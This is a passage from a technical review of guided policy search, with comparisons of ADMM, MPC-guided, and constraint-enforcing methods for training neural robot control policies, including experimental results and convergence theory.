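with separate coefficients for every time step. A broader model, fitted to data from all time steps and several earlier rounds, serves as a prior and reduces the number of trials needed. The local model is valid only near the recorded motion, so the teacher's step includes a second KL limit, this time between the teacher's new and previous trajectory distributions. Without it, Levine and colleagues warn, the optimisation would diverge. This limit keeps the teacher close to its data and does nothing to enforce agreement with the policy.

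The network doesn't need the same inputs as the teacher. In these experiments, the teacher received the position of the object it was working on, while the network had to infer it from camera images. Since no formula relates states to images, the algorithm uses recorded pairs of the two to fit a linear approximation of how the network's output varies with the state, which it then uses to evaluate the teacher's KL term.

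### Four tasks on a physical robot

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A network with about 92,000 weights turned a camera image and the arm's configuration into seven torques, 20 times a second. They tested it at the training positions, at new positions, and at the training positions with distracting objects or changed surroundings in view.

| Task | Training trials on the robot | Success, training positions | Success, new positions | Success, visual distractors |
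|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 156 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a block into a shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 240 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 288 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

Each percentage comes from 12 to 60 attempts. The hammer tests at new positions also used new grasps. Each training trial lasted five seconds. Training took three to four hours per task, most of it computation, with about 15 minutes of robot trials. The trial counts exclude roughly 1,000 images the robot collected beforehand to train the vision layers.

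This is very little robot data for a network that maps images to torques. But the experiments don't show how much the agreement constraint contributed, because the comparison methods trained the vision layers differently. When those layers were trained only to locate the target and then fixed, success on the bottle task at training positions fell from 88.9 to 55.6 per cent. The results measure task completion. The cost function rewarded closeness to the target and low torques, and the planning problem included no hard obstacle constraint.

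### Mirror descent and what its bound promises

Agreement holds only once the multipliers have converged, and on a physical robot engineers may stop after a handful of rounds. Levine and colleagues used two to four rounds of end-to-end training per task. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent*, therefore asked what can be said about the policy before convergence. Their own algorithm drops the multipliers. In each round, every teacher solves

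minimise Eₚ[Σₜ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to D(p‖π) ≤ ε,

where the divergence now compares whole trajectories. The supervised step then fits the network to the teachers' distributions.

This alternation resembles mirror descent, which takes a step of limited length, measured by a divergence, and then projects the result back onto the permitted set. Here that set contains the distributions the network can produce, and regression performs the projection. The match is exact if the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the regression is a convex problem solved exactly. Under those assumptions the policy improves steadily from round to round. Nonlinear dynamics or a neural network make the projection approximate. Montgomery and Levine also interpret the earlier multiplier versions as approximate mirror descent, in which the multipliers adjust the step length over several rounds but never strictly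 enforce it.

For the nonlinear case they prove a bound on the policy's cost. Let Dₜ be the largest divergence D(p‖π) at any state at step t, ℓmax the highest possible cost of one step, and Qₜ the highest possible total cost from step t to the end. Then

policy's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + Σₜ √(2Dₜ) (ℓmax + 2Qₜ).

The first term in the bracket accounts for the policy and the teacher choosing different controls at the same state. The second accounts for the policy drifting into states that the teacher rarely visits, so it includes all the remaining cost. Lowering either the teacher's cost or the divergence lowers the bound.

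For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and Dₜ is 0.0001 at every step. If the two distributions have equal spreads, their means differ by about 1.4 per cent of a standard deviation. The added term is then √0.0002 × 100 × 102, or about 144, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 100. Dₜ would have to be below about 0.000000005 to bring the term down to 1. Montgomery and Levine call the bound very loose and report that optimising it directly makes learning very slow. They use it as a guide for adjusting ε.

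If we set the cost to 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, the same inequality bounds the expected number of steps in collision. With these numbers, this safety bound is useless unless the agreement is almost perfect. The bound also depends on the largest divergence at any state, whereas the algorithm limits only the average divergence over the states that the teacher visits.

In simulation, Montgomery and Levine compared four variants of their algorithm with the multiplier version, which uses Bregman ADMM, on a seven-joint arm that had to push a peg into a tight hole. After 12 rounds, the multiplier version succeeded in 74 per cent of cases and the new variants in 83 to 90 per cent. In a harder task, where only the teachers knew where the hole was and the network had to search for it by feel, the corresponding figures were 82.5 per cent and 85 to 95 per cent. The spreads over ten runs overlap,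 and in earlier rounds the multiplier version was sometimes level or ahead. The new variants have a clearer advantage in tuning, because the multiplier version has four settings that strongly affect its results, and Montgomery and Levine had to search for good values.

The blind task also shows why the teachers have to adapt. A teacher given the hole's position can move straight to it, but a network that receives the same readings for all four positions can't copy four different direct movements. According to Montgomery and Levine, the network cannot succeed unless the teachers change their behaviour.

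### An MPC teacher at the controls

In the PR2 experiments, the network never controlled the robot during training. This protects the hardware only if the teacher is reliable. A teacher controller computed offline from a slightly wrong model can crash a drone before the network controls it.

*Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (Zhang, Kahn and colleagues, 2015) uses model predictive control (MPC) to fly a simulated quadrotor during training. An offline optimiser first plans a long trajectory, with the multiplier and KL terms in its objective. MPC then replans over a short horizon from the drone's current state, using a cost that favours states the long plan would visit and controls the network would output. MPC receives the drone's full state, while the network receives velocities, orientation and 30 laser distance readings, but not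 position.

To test the effect of model errors, Zhang and colleagues gave the two rotors on one side an 8 per cent speed bias that the model left out. With the offline controllers, the drone crashed 46 times while training around a single cylinder and 76 times in a straight hallway. With the MPC teacher, it didn't crash at all over the same five training rounds, which comes to 360 flights around the cylinder and 120 in the hallway by the stated settings. When the researchers rounded every model parameter to one significant digit, the offline version crashed too often to finish training, while the full MPC method again had no crashes.

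The trained networks were much less reliable than their teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested them without MPC in an endless forest of cylinders and in a winding hallway. With an accurate model, the average flight lasted 53 seconds in the forest and 35 in the hallway, presumably because most flights ended in a crash. The hallway results with the rotor bias show most clearly that safety during training differs from safety of the final network. The offline method crashed 76 times during training and the full MPC method never did, yet their final networks flew for about the same time, 26 and 28.5 seconds, with large spreads. In the forest, the MPC-trained network did better, flying for 96 seconds compared with 60.

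The method also had a practical drawback, as it needed to return the drone to exactly the same starting states. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, removed this requirement. At each moment, their MPC teacher solves

minimise (expected cost from now to the end) + μ D(p(u | xₜ)‖π(u | oₜ; θ)),

where oₜ is what the network observes. It counts disagreement only at the present step, because predicting future disagreement would require a model of the sensors. There are no multipliers.

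PLATO flies the drone with the modified teacher, but at every state it also computes a second control without the KL term and trains the network on that one. This brings the training states closer to those that the network will visit, but it doesn't adapt the targets to what the network can reproduce. In the earlier two-state example, PLATO would therefore give the same answer as plain imitation, which breaks the limit.

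Kahn and colleagues trained networks to fly through a simulated canyon at 6 metres per second and a forest at 2, using either laser readings or a tiny camera image. PLATO averaged less than one crash per training round of two minutes' flight, about the same as unmodified MPC. They compared it with DAgger, proposed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, which gives the network some of the control during training so that the expert can label the states the network reaches. DAgger crashed more often as the network took over. When the surroundings changed from canyon to forest partway through training, the methods that ran the network crashed often, while PLATO still averaged less than one crash per round because its teacher can depart from the network's actions.

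The weight μ sets how far the teacher departs from ordinary MPC, with no departure at μ = 0. As μ grows, the teacher copies the half-trained network more closely and loses MPC's protection, which makes training more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues start with μ at zero and increase it until the teacher's flying begins to get worse.

PLATO evaluates the finished network by its mean time to failure over 200 flights per setting. Its networks lasted at least as long as those of the other methods, although some versions of DAgger reached similar times after many more training crashes. The paper's theorem bounds the network's expected cost, not its probability of crashing. Under this bound, the excess over the optimal cost grows in proportion to the task's length, rather than to its square as in plain imitation. The bound requires that the network match the teacher well at the training states, that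 the teacher stay close to the network, and that an expert be able to recover quickly from the network's mistakes. Without quick recovery, PLATO may do no better than plain imitation.

In most of this work, the constraint is that the policy and its teacher agree, not that the robot stays within a safety limit. Even the drones' teachers treat obstacles as a cost. PLATO adds a cost of 1,000 for every metre by which the drone enters a safety margin around an obstacle, and 1,000 times the squared error in its speed. Half a metre inside the margin therefore costs 500, the same as flying 0.71 metres per second too slowly, so the optimiser may enter the margin to keep up its speed. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, count guaranteed constraint satisfaction, relative to a particular model, among the strengths of MPC, but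 these teachers don't use it. A Gaussian policy also can't guarantee a hard limit unless its output is clipped, because it gives every torque some probability.

### Guided policy optimisation

At least one method from 2025 builds directly on guided policy search. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) replaces the trajectory optimiser with a second network, the guider, which learns by reinforcement learning and receives information that the final policy, the learner, won't have. In each round, the guider collects data and updates its policy, the learner is trained to match the guider, and the guider is then moved back to the learner's policy.

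A small example shows why the guider has to move back towards the learner. A prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and it is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A teacher who knows where the prize is always opens the correct door. A learner who doesn't know, but imitates this teacher, opens each door half the time and wins 0.75 on average, although always choosing the left door would win 1 on average. Li and colleagues prove that, if the guider updates by mirror descent and then returns exactly to the learner's policy, the learner's own updates follow a constrained form of mirror descent, as if it were learning from rewards directly.

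In practice, a KL penalty replaces the exact return, and its weight rises when guider and learner are too far apart and falls when they are very close. In simulated movement tasks with noisy sensors, no velocity readings and no safety constraint, penalising the guider for diverging from the learner gave better results than training the guider freely and then imitating it. However, a learner trained directly on rewards, with extra information used only to estimate how well it was doing, generally beat one trained only to imitate the guider. The best versions combined imitation with rewards.

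The limit on the distance between guider and learner also has to be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues found that, on the harder memory tasks, a loose KL threshold let the guider move beyond what the learner could reproduce, and the learner never managed to match it.

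## Does enforced agreement work better than plain imitation in experiments?

In simulation, policies trained jointly with their optimiser usually achieve lower task cost than policies fitted once to the optimiser's plans. The improvement is often modest, and a simpler method, matching the optimiser's feedback gains as well as its controls, can achieve most of it. Enforcing agreement has helped most where a network could not copy the optimiser's original plans. There is much less evidence on safety, because most of the experiments below measured task cost or prediction error, and only one measured how far the policy exceeded a limit on the robot's state.

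### Agreement or slope matching?

Mordatch and Todorov tested their ADMM method on four simulated systems: a ball rolling to a target point, a two-link swimmer reaching and holding a forward speed against a current, a human-like arm reaching for points in space, and a two-dimensional figure walking a short distance with help from a very weak force on its trunk. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 10 units, or three of 25 for the walker. Each learned from 100 two-second trajectories, which gave 10,000 training examples.

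Each network was trained in three ways. "Regression" is plain imitation. "Regression with gains" also fits the network only once, but penalises errors in the slope of the network's output as well as in the output itself. The ADMM version keeps the slope penalty and adds multipliers and repeated replanning. Each policy then controlled its system in 1,000 test trials, and the table gives the average total cost.

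| System | Regression | Regression with gains | ADMM with gains | Training time, regression with gains | Training time, ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.0119 | 0.00192 | 0.00167 | 131 s | 680 s |
| Swimmer | 1.03 | 0.114 | 0.0743 | 331 s | 1,411 s |
| Arm | 0.0195 | 0.00903 | 0.00702 | 170 s | 701 s |
| Walker | 0.0992 | 0.00754 | 0.00524 | 467 s | 2,011 s |

For the walker, slope matching alone cut the cost by a factor of 13, and ADMM then cut the remainder by 30 per cent, so about 98 per cent of the total improvement over plain imitation came from slope matching. On the arm, where slope matching helped least, its share was still 84 per cent. ADMM improved on regression with gains by between 13 per cent (for the ball) and 35 per cent (for the swimmer). Mordatch and Todorov did not report ADMM without slope matching, so it is unclear how much agreement would achieve by itself.

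ADMM ran for up to 15 rounds, but each round started from the previous solution, so training took only four to five times as long as regression with gains.

ADMM's advantage was larger when data were scarce. With only 10 training trajectories for the arm instead of 100, the cost of plain regression rose ninefold, to 0.179. The cost rose to 0.0145 for regression with gains and to 0.0102 for ADMM. ADMM's cost was therefore 30 per cent lower than that of regression with gains, compared with 22 per cent lower with 100 trajectories.

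In the same figures, going from 10 to 100 trajectories lowered the cost of regression with gains by 38 per cent. If that trend continued, using ADMM's training time for about four times as many trajectories would lower the cost to roughly 0.0067, slightly below ADMM's 0.0070. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they make it doubtful that ADMM was the best use of the time on this task.

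Mordatch and Todorov compared the two methods' plans and fitting error during training on the walker, giving each method equal computing time. ADMM greatly reduced the fitting error, and its plans performed the task almost as well as the unmodified ones. However, the better fit didn't dramatically improve the policy, and they concluded that they needed harder tasks. A likely reason the policy didn't improve more is that the original plans were already fairly easy to copy, which left little for agreement to improve.

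Slope matching matters more on unstable systems. Le Lidec and colleagues found that it made rollouts markedly more stable on an inverted pendulum, which has to balance upright. On a double pendulum and a simulated UR5 industrial arm, training converged only with slope matching and an optimiser that included the robot's limits.

### Smoothing the policy instead

Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*, considered slope matching too expensive for large datasets and looked for a substitute. Their method, VERONICA, uses the same kind of ADMM as Mordatch and Todorov. Its regression step solves

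minimise Σ ‖π(x; θ) − u‖² + α Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ d of ‖π(x; θ) − π(x + δ; θ)‖² over the weights θ.

For each training state x, the algorithm searches for the small disturbance δ that changes the policy's output the most. It then adjusts the weights to make that change smaller. Unlike slope matching, this favours a flat response even where the optimiser's gains are large.

Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. The ordinary version alternates between finding the worst disturbance and adjusting the weights. The Stackelberg version also accounts for how the worst disturbance will change when the weights do. It is named after a type of game in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. The comparison policy was trained with random Gaussian disturbances instead. The table gives the average final distance between hand and target over 100 reaching tasks with a simulated three-joint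 Kuka arm.

| Test condition | Random disturbances | Ordinary version | Stackelberg version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 16.2 cm | 6.3 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Sensor noise | 17.5 cm | 7.1 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Random disturbances to the motion | 17.3 cm | 8.7 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Each link 0.25 kg lighter than in the model | 21.4 cm | 5.2 cm | 12.3 cm |

Smoothing clearly helped, although neither version was best throughout. The ordinary version did better with lighter links than with no disturbance, and the Stackelberg version did much worse. Small differences in the table mean little because the spreads between tasks were 2 to 10 centimetres.

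This compares ways of smoothing the policy and has no plain-imitation baseline, but it shows that agreement at the training states isn't enough for reliable control. Without smoothing, or with only random disturbances, the policy failed to produce stable motion from some starting states, even in an undisturbed simulator. The ordinary version was unstable in 2 per cent of runs and the Stackelberg version in none.

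A stable motion can still miss its target by a wide margin. The Stackelberg version's median error was 12.3 centimetres for a five-joint arm and 13.2 centimetres for a seven-joint arm. Zhao and colleagues describe this increase as not significant, but a 13-centimetre miss would be too large for most manipulation tasks. Mordatch and Todorov reported a gentler increase for planar arms, whose average task error rose from 0.034 with two links to 0.042 with ten.

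### When the network cannot copy the plan

Enforced agreement should help most when the network cannot reproduce the optimiser's best plan. Le Lidec and colleagues tested one such case, the mismatch in torque limits. They used a linear system with limited controls, the two pendulums and the UR5 arm. Training each policy took about five minutes on a laptop.

Leaving the limits out of the optimiser made only a slight difference on the linear system, but it made the policies much worse on the inverted pendulum. The double pendulum is chaotic, so small departures from the plan grow quickly. PODS, an earlier method that omits the limits, lost control of its rollouts there, and its policy reached its maximum torque.

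These tests support giving the optimiser and the network the same limits, which plain imitation could do too. Projected DDP, the algorithm without multipliers, also benefited from shared limits. Evidence for the hard agreement constraint itself comes from the linear system, where Le Lidec and colleagues compared their algorithms with Mordatch and Todorov's softer formulation. The softer version was less precise and progressed more slowly. But it also performed worse than PODS, which has no multipliers, and Le Lidec and colleagues had to implement both earlier methods themselves.

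On the UR5, convergence depended noticeably on the penalty weight μ. Starting the solver from the trained policy's rollout avoided the worst cases, which otherwise took more than 100 iterations.

The main results are learning curves of task performance. The policies could not exceed their torque limits, so there were no torque violations to count. The tasks that Le Lidec and colleagues describe have no obstacles.

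### Walking with an exoskeleton

Imitation faces a different obstacle on the Atalante exoskeleton, where a small change in the task can make the optimal plan change abruptly. Atalante has six motorised joints in each leg and lets its wearer walk without crutches. Its maker, Wandercraft, needs a new gait for each wearer and each combination of step length and speed.

Duburcq and colleagues developed Guided Trajectory Learning (GTL) for an exoskeleton. GTL describes each task with 16 numbers, of which four give the wearer's height and weight and the exoskeleton's thigh and shank lengths, and twelve describe the gait. From these, the network predicts the gait's duration and 4,800 other numbers, which are the positions and speeds of all 12 joints at 200 moments. GTL first optimises a gait for each task and fits the network to these gaits, which is plain imitation. It then repeats the same three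 steps as PLAL, with predicted gaits in place of controls, except that each multiplier update adds only a fraction α of the remaining difference between the optimised and predicted gaits.

The experiments used only GTL-0, the version with α = 0, in which the multipliers stay at zero. This halves the storage and lets the algorithm draw new tasks in every round. Duburcq and colleagues argue that GTL-0 can only do worse than the full method, so its results should be a lower bound. That isn't certain, because GTL-0 may gain from new tasks, while the full method would have to keep the same ones throughout. The experiments test whether using a penalty to adapt the gaits to the network helps.

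Enforced agreement helped a great deal. With 70,000 tasks and a penalty weight of 5, GTL-0 converged in two rounds. Duburcq and colleagues measured the largest joint-angle error in each predicted gait on test tasks. They set the threshold at 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, because the exoskeleton's controller normally makes tracking errors of up to that size and the exoskeleton still walks stably.

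| Method | Mean of the largest error | Gaits above 0.01 rad | Gaits above 0.015 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.0201 rad | 50.3% | 16.1% |
| GTL-0 | 0.0074 rad | 10.5% | 4.46% |

Plain imitation also made some large errors. For its mean error to reach 0.0201 radians, the worst 16 per cent of gaits must have had an average error of at least 0.047 radians, or 2.7 degrees.

This happened because the ankle angle at a given point in the optimal gait sometimes jumped to a different value as the requested step length increased smoothly. A continuous network cannot reproduce such a jump, so its predictions near the jump are wrong on both sides. After one round of replanning with the penalty, the gaits changed smoothly with step length and the network could fit them.

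Duburcq and colleagues then tried the gaits on the real exoskeleton with six able-bodied people of different builds. Most of the gaits from plain imitation were unstable, so there are no speed measurements for that method. The vast majority of GTL-0's gaits were stable, and all were stable when the requested step length and duration stayed within 90 per cent of their ranges. The wearers' average speeds were close to the requested ones, between about 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or falls, but a difference this large on a physical robot is strong evidence for adapting the plans.

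Because a separate controller tracks the predicted gait, the result may not carry over to a policy that outputs torques directly.

A small prediction error does not establish that a gait satisfies every constraint. In a supplement, Duburcq and colleagues bound the violation for tasks outside the training set. The bound grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest training task. Each task is described by 16 numbers, so with N training tasks that distance shrinks only like (log N / N)^(1/16). Increasing N from 70,000 to 700,000 would therefore reduce the bound by only about 12 per cent. A prediction may also violate the dynamics equation, which is one of the constraints, and Duburcq and colleagues rely on the tracking controller to absorb the resulting error.

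### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Some of these studies also compared their methods with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Le Lidec and colleagues compared theirs with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). On the constrained linear system, the methods that used a model needed roughly a tenth as many samples as PPO and SAC and reached more precise solutions. Le Lidec and colleagues attribute the difference in precision to noise in the gradients that PPO and SAC estimate from samples.

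The faster methods included PODS and projected DDP, neither of which uses multipliers. The result therefore supports using the model's derivatives, whether or not training also enforces agreement.

Zhao and colleagues reported that VERONICA consistently achieved lower costs than PPO on the three-joint arm. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because they give PPO's budget as three million time steps but also describe it as equal to their own 1,000 trajectories of 300 steps, which total 300,000 time steps. Counting only finished trajectories also leaves out the many model evaluations a trajectory optimiser makes while searching for each one.

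### Measuring constraint violations

Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, measured how far their trained policy exceeded a speed limit. Their algorithm, ADMM-PB, has no separate trajectory optimiser. It runs the policy in simulation, copies the resulting states and controls, and changes each copied value that breaks a limit to the nearest permitted value. It then trains the policy so that its rollout agrees with the corrected copy. The controller's design keeps the system stable whatever the weights are, so the multipliers only have to handle the limits.

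Write X(θ) for the states and controls in the policy's rollouts, Y for the corrected copy and J(θ) for the average task cost. With Λ standing for the multipliers divided by μ, each round of ADMM-PB has three steps:

1. Take a few gradient steps on J(θ) + (μ/2)‖X(θ) − Y + Λ‖², averaging the penalty over the training scenarios.
2. Set Y to the permitted values nearest to X(θ) + Λ.
3. Add X(θ) − Y to Λ.

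Suppose a robot's speed limit is 0.5 metres per second and the policy reaches 0.6. If Λ starts at zero, the copy's speed is 0.5 and Λ becomes 0.1. In the next round, the penalty pulls the policy towards 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. As in PLAL, a repeated error moves the target further in the opposite direction.

The second step treats every instant separately and ignores the dynamics, so the corrected copy may describe an impossible motion, and it becomes a real one only when it matches the rollout. However, the residual measures constraint violation more directly than in PLAL, because ADMM-PB compares whole rollouts. PLAL compares controls along the optimiser's plan, which misses how small differences can grow once the policy is in control.

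The test system was a point-mass robot that had to travel from about (2, 2) metres to the origin, past a round obstacle, without exceeding 0.5 metres per second along either axis. Only the speed limit was a constraint, while the obstacle remained a term in the cost. This is because the algorithm requires convex sets, where any point between two permitted points is also permitted, and the space around an obstacle is not convex.

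Giacomelli and colleagues trained the policy on 8 simulated scenarios and tested it on 50, all with random disturbances. The baseline was a network of the same design, trained for the same number of passes. It used an added penalty for approaching or exceeding the speed limit instead of multipliers, and they tried seven weights for this penalty. The violation score in the table is the squared excess speed summed over both axes, 250 time steps and 50 runs.

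| Method | Task cost | Obstacle cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM-PB | 469.8 | 53.9 | 0.39 |
| Soft penalty, weight 1 | 241.8 | 8.6 | 1,218.3 |
| Weight 10 | 252.8 | 6.0 | 902.8 |
| Weight 100 | 376.6 | 77.7 | 18.93 |
| Weight 1,000 | 413.9 | 21.8 | 5.56 |
| Weight 10,000 | 456.9 | 15.4 | 5.20 |
| Weight 100,000 | 486.6 | 79.8 | 2.99 |
| Weight 1,000,000 | 512.0 | 351.9 | 0.75 |

ADMM-PB had a lower violation score than the penalty method at every weight tested. The two largest weights did worse than ADMM-PB on all three measures, and the largest also led to collisions. With a weight of 10,000, the task cost was 3 per cent lower than with ADMM-PB, but the violation score was 13 times as high. Smaller weights let the robot reach the origin faster by breaking the speed limit more.

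ADMM-PB did not eliminate violations. A score of 0.39 would result if 100 of the 25,000 values checked exceeded the limit by about 0.06 metres per second each, though it doesn't measure the largest excess. Giacomelli and colleagues note that the simulated disturbances are unbounded, so they could not expect the policy to meet a hard limit in every test.

The obstacle results are less favourable. ADMM-PB had no collisions, but its obstacle cost was 3.5 times that of the baseline with weight 10,000, so it came closer to the obstacle or stayed near it for longer. The multipliers improved compliance with the limit they applied to, but obstacle avoidance was still traded off against the task cost.

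Giacomelli and colleagues present the main practical advantage of ADMM-PB as not needing delicate penalty tuning. But ADMM-PB has other settings, and in a search over 107 combinations, the growth factor for μ had the largest effect on the residuals. The search compared only residuals after 100 rounds, so it doesn't establish how sensitive the final violations are to these settings. Giacomelli and colleagues also report smoother training than with the baseline, but the two training losses are different quantities because only one includes the soft penalty.

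### Missing measurements

None of these studies trains one policy by plain imitation and another with multipliers, using the same optimiser with a hard obstacle constraint, and then compares their collisions. Milios and colleagues counted time steps inside an obstacle, but they compared plain imitation with training on a different regression target, without any agreement constraint. ADMM-PB's baseline was a soft penalty.

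Task cost can't replace this measurement. In the two-state example, plain imitation had a lower cost than the policy that stayed within the limit, so it would rank first in a comparison that averages only cost, as Mordatch and Todorov's does.

It is also unclear how much the multipliers themselves contribute. The exoskeleton results came from a penalty alone, and the large improvements in the other studies often came with slope matching or with torque limits in the optimiser. Mordatch and Todorov, like Giacomelli and colleagues, report one average per method and no spread over repeated training runs, although training a network from different initial weights can produce noticeably different policies. This variation between runs may partly explain why the obstacle costs in the ADMM-PB table fall and rise again as the penalty weight increases.

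A more informative experiment would compare regression with gains on a larger dataset, replanning with a penalty alone, and replanning with multipliers, using the same network, optimiser and computing time for all three. It would train each method several times and count constraint violations from new starting states, first in simulation and then on the robot.

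## When does the procedure converge, and what if the constraints conflict?

For convex problems with a linear agreement constraint, ADMM drives the disagreement between the policy and the optimiser to zero if a solution exists. Neural network policies break these assumptions, and more general theorems don't fully cover policy training, so engineers have to measure convergence instead of relying on a proof. If no policy can satisfy all the constraints at once, the multipliers grow without limit, and the policy may settle on a compromise that violates several constraints.

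### The convex guarantee

A cost is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is also a global one. Boyd's result applies when the costs and limits are convex and a linear constraint joins two blocks of variables. If a solution and matching multipliers exist, ADMM brings the disagreement to zero and the cost to its optimum for any positive penalty weight μ.

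The two-state example meets these conditions because its policy, θx, is linear in the weight. In this example, μ affects only how long training takes. With μ = 0.1, the policy's excess over the limit would eventually shrink by about 7 per cent per round, compared with about half for μ = 1. In *Convergence rates for an inexact linearized ADMM for nonsmooth nonconvex optimization*, El Bourkhissi and Necoara (2025) cite a general rate for convex problems, under which cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds, or about three times as many if the cost function curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

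The restriction to two blocks matters because ADMM with three blocks can diverge even on a simple convex problem, as Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015) point out in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*. An algorithm that updates plans, weights and state copies one after another has three blocks.

The other assumptions also fail for a robot with a neural policy. Planning around an obstacle and fitting a network are both nonconvex problems. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the weights from before and after the swap usually gives a worse network. The agreement constraint u = π(x; θ) is nonlinear in the weights and, in PLAL, also in the state x, which belongs to the optimiser's block of variables.

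No one solves the regression exactly, either. ADMM-PB makes only six gradient passes per round. Convergence proofs often allow such errors if their sum over infinitely many rounds is finite, but a fixed number of passes per round doesn't guarantee a finite sum.

### A non-convex problem with two variables

Wang and colleagues give a small problem that shows how non-convexity can upset a multiplier method:

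minimise x² − y² subject to x = y and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Every permitted point has an objective value of zero, so all of them are solutions. Suppose an algorithm minimises the augmented Lagrangian over x and y together and then updates the multiplier. With μ = 6, x ends up alternating between −1 and 1, and the disagreement approaches 2. Wang and colleagues prove that this method diverges for any bounded sequence of penalty weights.

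ADMM, which minimises over one variable at a time, converges for any fixed μ above 4. With μ = 6, starting from y = 0.5 and a multiplier of zero, it reaches x = y = 0.5625 in the second round and stays there. The method works here because it alternates between the variables, which is usually done to reduce computation.

The penalty has to be large because −y² has a second derivative of −2, and the penalty adds μ to that. If μ is below 2, the objective has no minimum over y. In a non-convex problem, whether the method works at all can therefore depend on μ.

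### The convergence claim for the exoskeleton

Duburcq and colleagues state a convergence result, based on earlier work on non-convex problems, for the method they used on Atalante. They first make the coupling linear by treating the network's predicted gaits as separate variables. The agreement constraint then requires only that two lists of numbers be equal. The nonlinearity moves into a separate condition that some choice of weights must produce the predicted gaits.

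Under their proposition, the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the gaits or predictions improves the cost to first order, if

- some set of gaits and weights satisfies every constraint, including exact agreement;
- every gait optimisation and every regression ends at a local or global minimum;
- the limit points are regular, meaning that the gradients of the constraints active there are linearly independent;
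- the gradient of the cost changes at a rate of at most L, and μ eventually stays above L. If the multipliers stay at zero, μ must instead grow without bound.

Duburcq and colleagues assume, without showing it, that some network weights give exact agreement. Those weights would have to produce a perfectly periodic gait for each of the 70,000 training tasks. A gait solver that reports success has probably found a local minimum, although they note that trajectory optimisation isn't guaranteed to converge. A local minimum is harder to assume for a network, since engineers usually stop training before it reaches one.

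Regularity fails in the paper's formulation of the problem, which defines the permitted predictions as those whose squared distance from the nearest possible network output is zero. Wherever a squared distance is zero, its gradient is also zero, and a set of vectors that includes zero is never linearly independent. The same difficulty arises when minimising u subject to (u − 1)² = 0. The solution is u = 1, but the constraint has zero slope there, so no finite multiplier can balance the cost's slope of 1. Writing the constraint as u − 1 = 0 removes the problem. A different description of the network's possible outputs might repair the proof in a similar way, but the paper doesn't give one.

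The experiment also didn't meet the proposition's conditions, because it kept the multipliers at zero without letting μ grow. The good results on the exoskeleton are therefore evidence about that training run and don't confirm the theory.

### Theorems for non-convex problems

The theorem of Wang and colleagues allows non-convex costs and some non-convex sets. It requires linear coupling, a large enough μ, and a final block (the one ADMM updates just before the multipliers) with a smooth cost and no hard limits. The block's optimality condition then ties the multiplier to the slope of that cost, so the multiplier can't change much when the block hardly moves.

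Policy training has no such block, even in the linear form that Duburcq and colleagues use, because the plans must obey hard limits and the predictions must be ones that the network can produce. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only stationary points, so training could still settle on the longer way around an obstacle.

El Bourkhissi and Necoara allow the coupling to be nonlinear in one block, as long as it is linear in the other. In each round, their algorithm replaces the nonlinear part of the constraint with a linear approximation at the current point. It also adds a penalty for moving far from that point, and increases the penalty if the approximation is too optimistic. To satisfy the first-order conditions within a tolerance ε, it needs at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so a tolerance ten times tighter may take a hundred times as many rounds.

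This theorem requires a feasible problem (one whose constraints can all hold at once) and assumes that the multipliers stay bounded. El Bourkhissi and Necoara say that proving boundedness for non-convex problems is an open question. They also require that the forces a constraint can exert change gradually from point to point. Planes and spheres satisfy this condition, but a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second doesn't, because it exerts no force just below the limit and can exert a force of any size exactly at it.

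ADMM-PB has the structure this theorem requires, because its constraint is nonlinear in the controller's weights and linear in the corrected copy. Giacomelli and colleagues call the theorem the closest match they found, but explain that it doesn't cover their method. ADMM-PB doesn't use the linear approximation or the penalty for moving, and it stops each round of training after six passes without checking that the result is good enough. They also consider the theorem's assumptions hard to verify when the constraint involves a whole rollout, and leave a convergence proof to future work.

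They also considered copying the controller's weights instead of its trajectories. This would make the coupling linear, but correcting the copy would then mean finding the nearest weights whose rollouts respect the limits. Those weights generally form a non-convex set, and finding the nearest ones is itself a hard problem. Duburcq and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they moved the nonlinearity from the coupling into the set of permitted predictions. Phiquepal and Toussaint prove convergence for their car planner, but it contains no learned policy.

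### When to stop, and how to set μ

In practice, training stops when certain measurements are small enough, but the disagreement alone can be misleading. Suppose there is a single state with task cost ½(u − 1)² and no limits, and the policy outputs one adjustable number θ, which starts at zero. In each round, the optimiser moves a fraction 1/(1 + μ) of the remaining distance towards 1, and the regression copies the result exactly, so the disagreement is zero after every round. After ten rounds, the policy reaches 0.999 with μ = 1 but only 0.095 with μ = 100.

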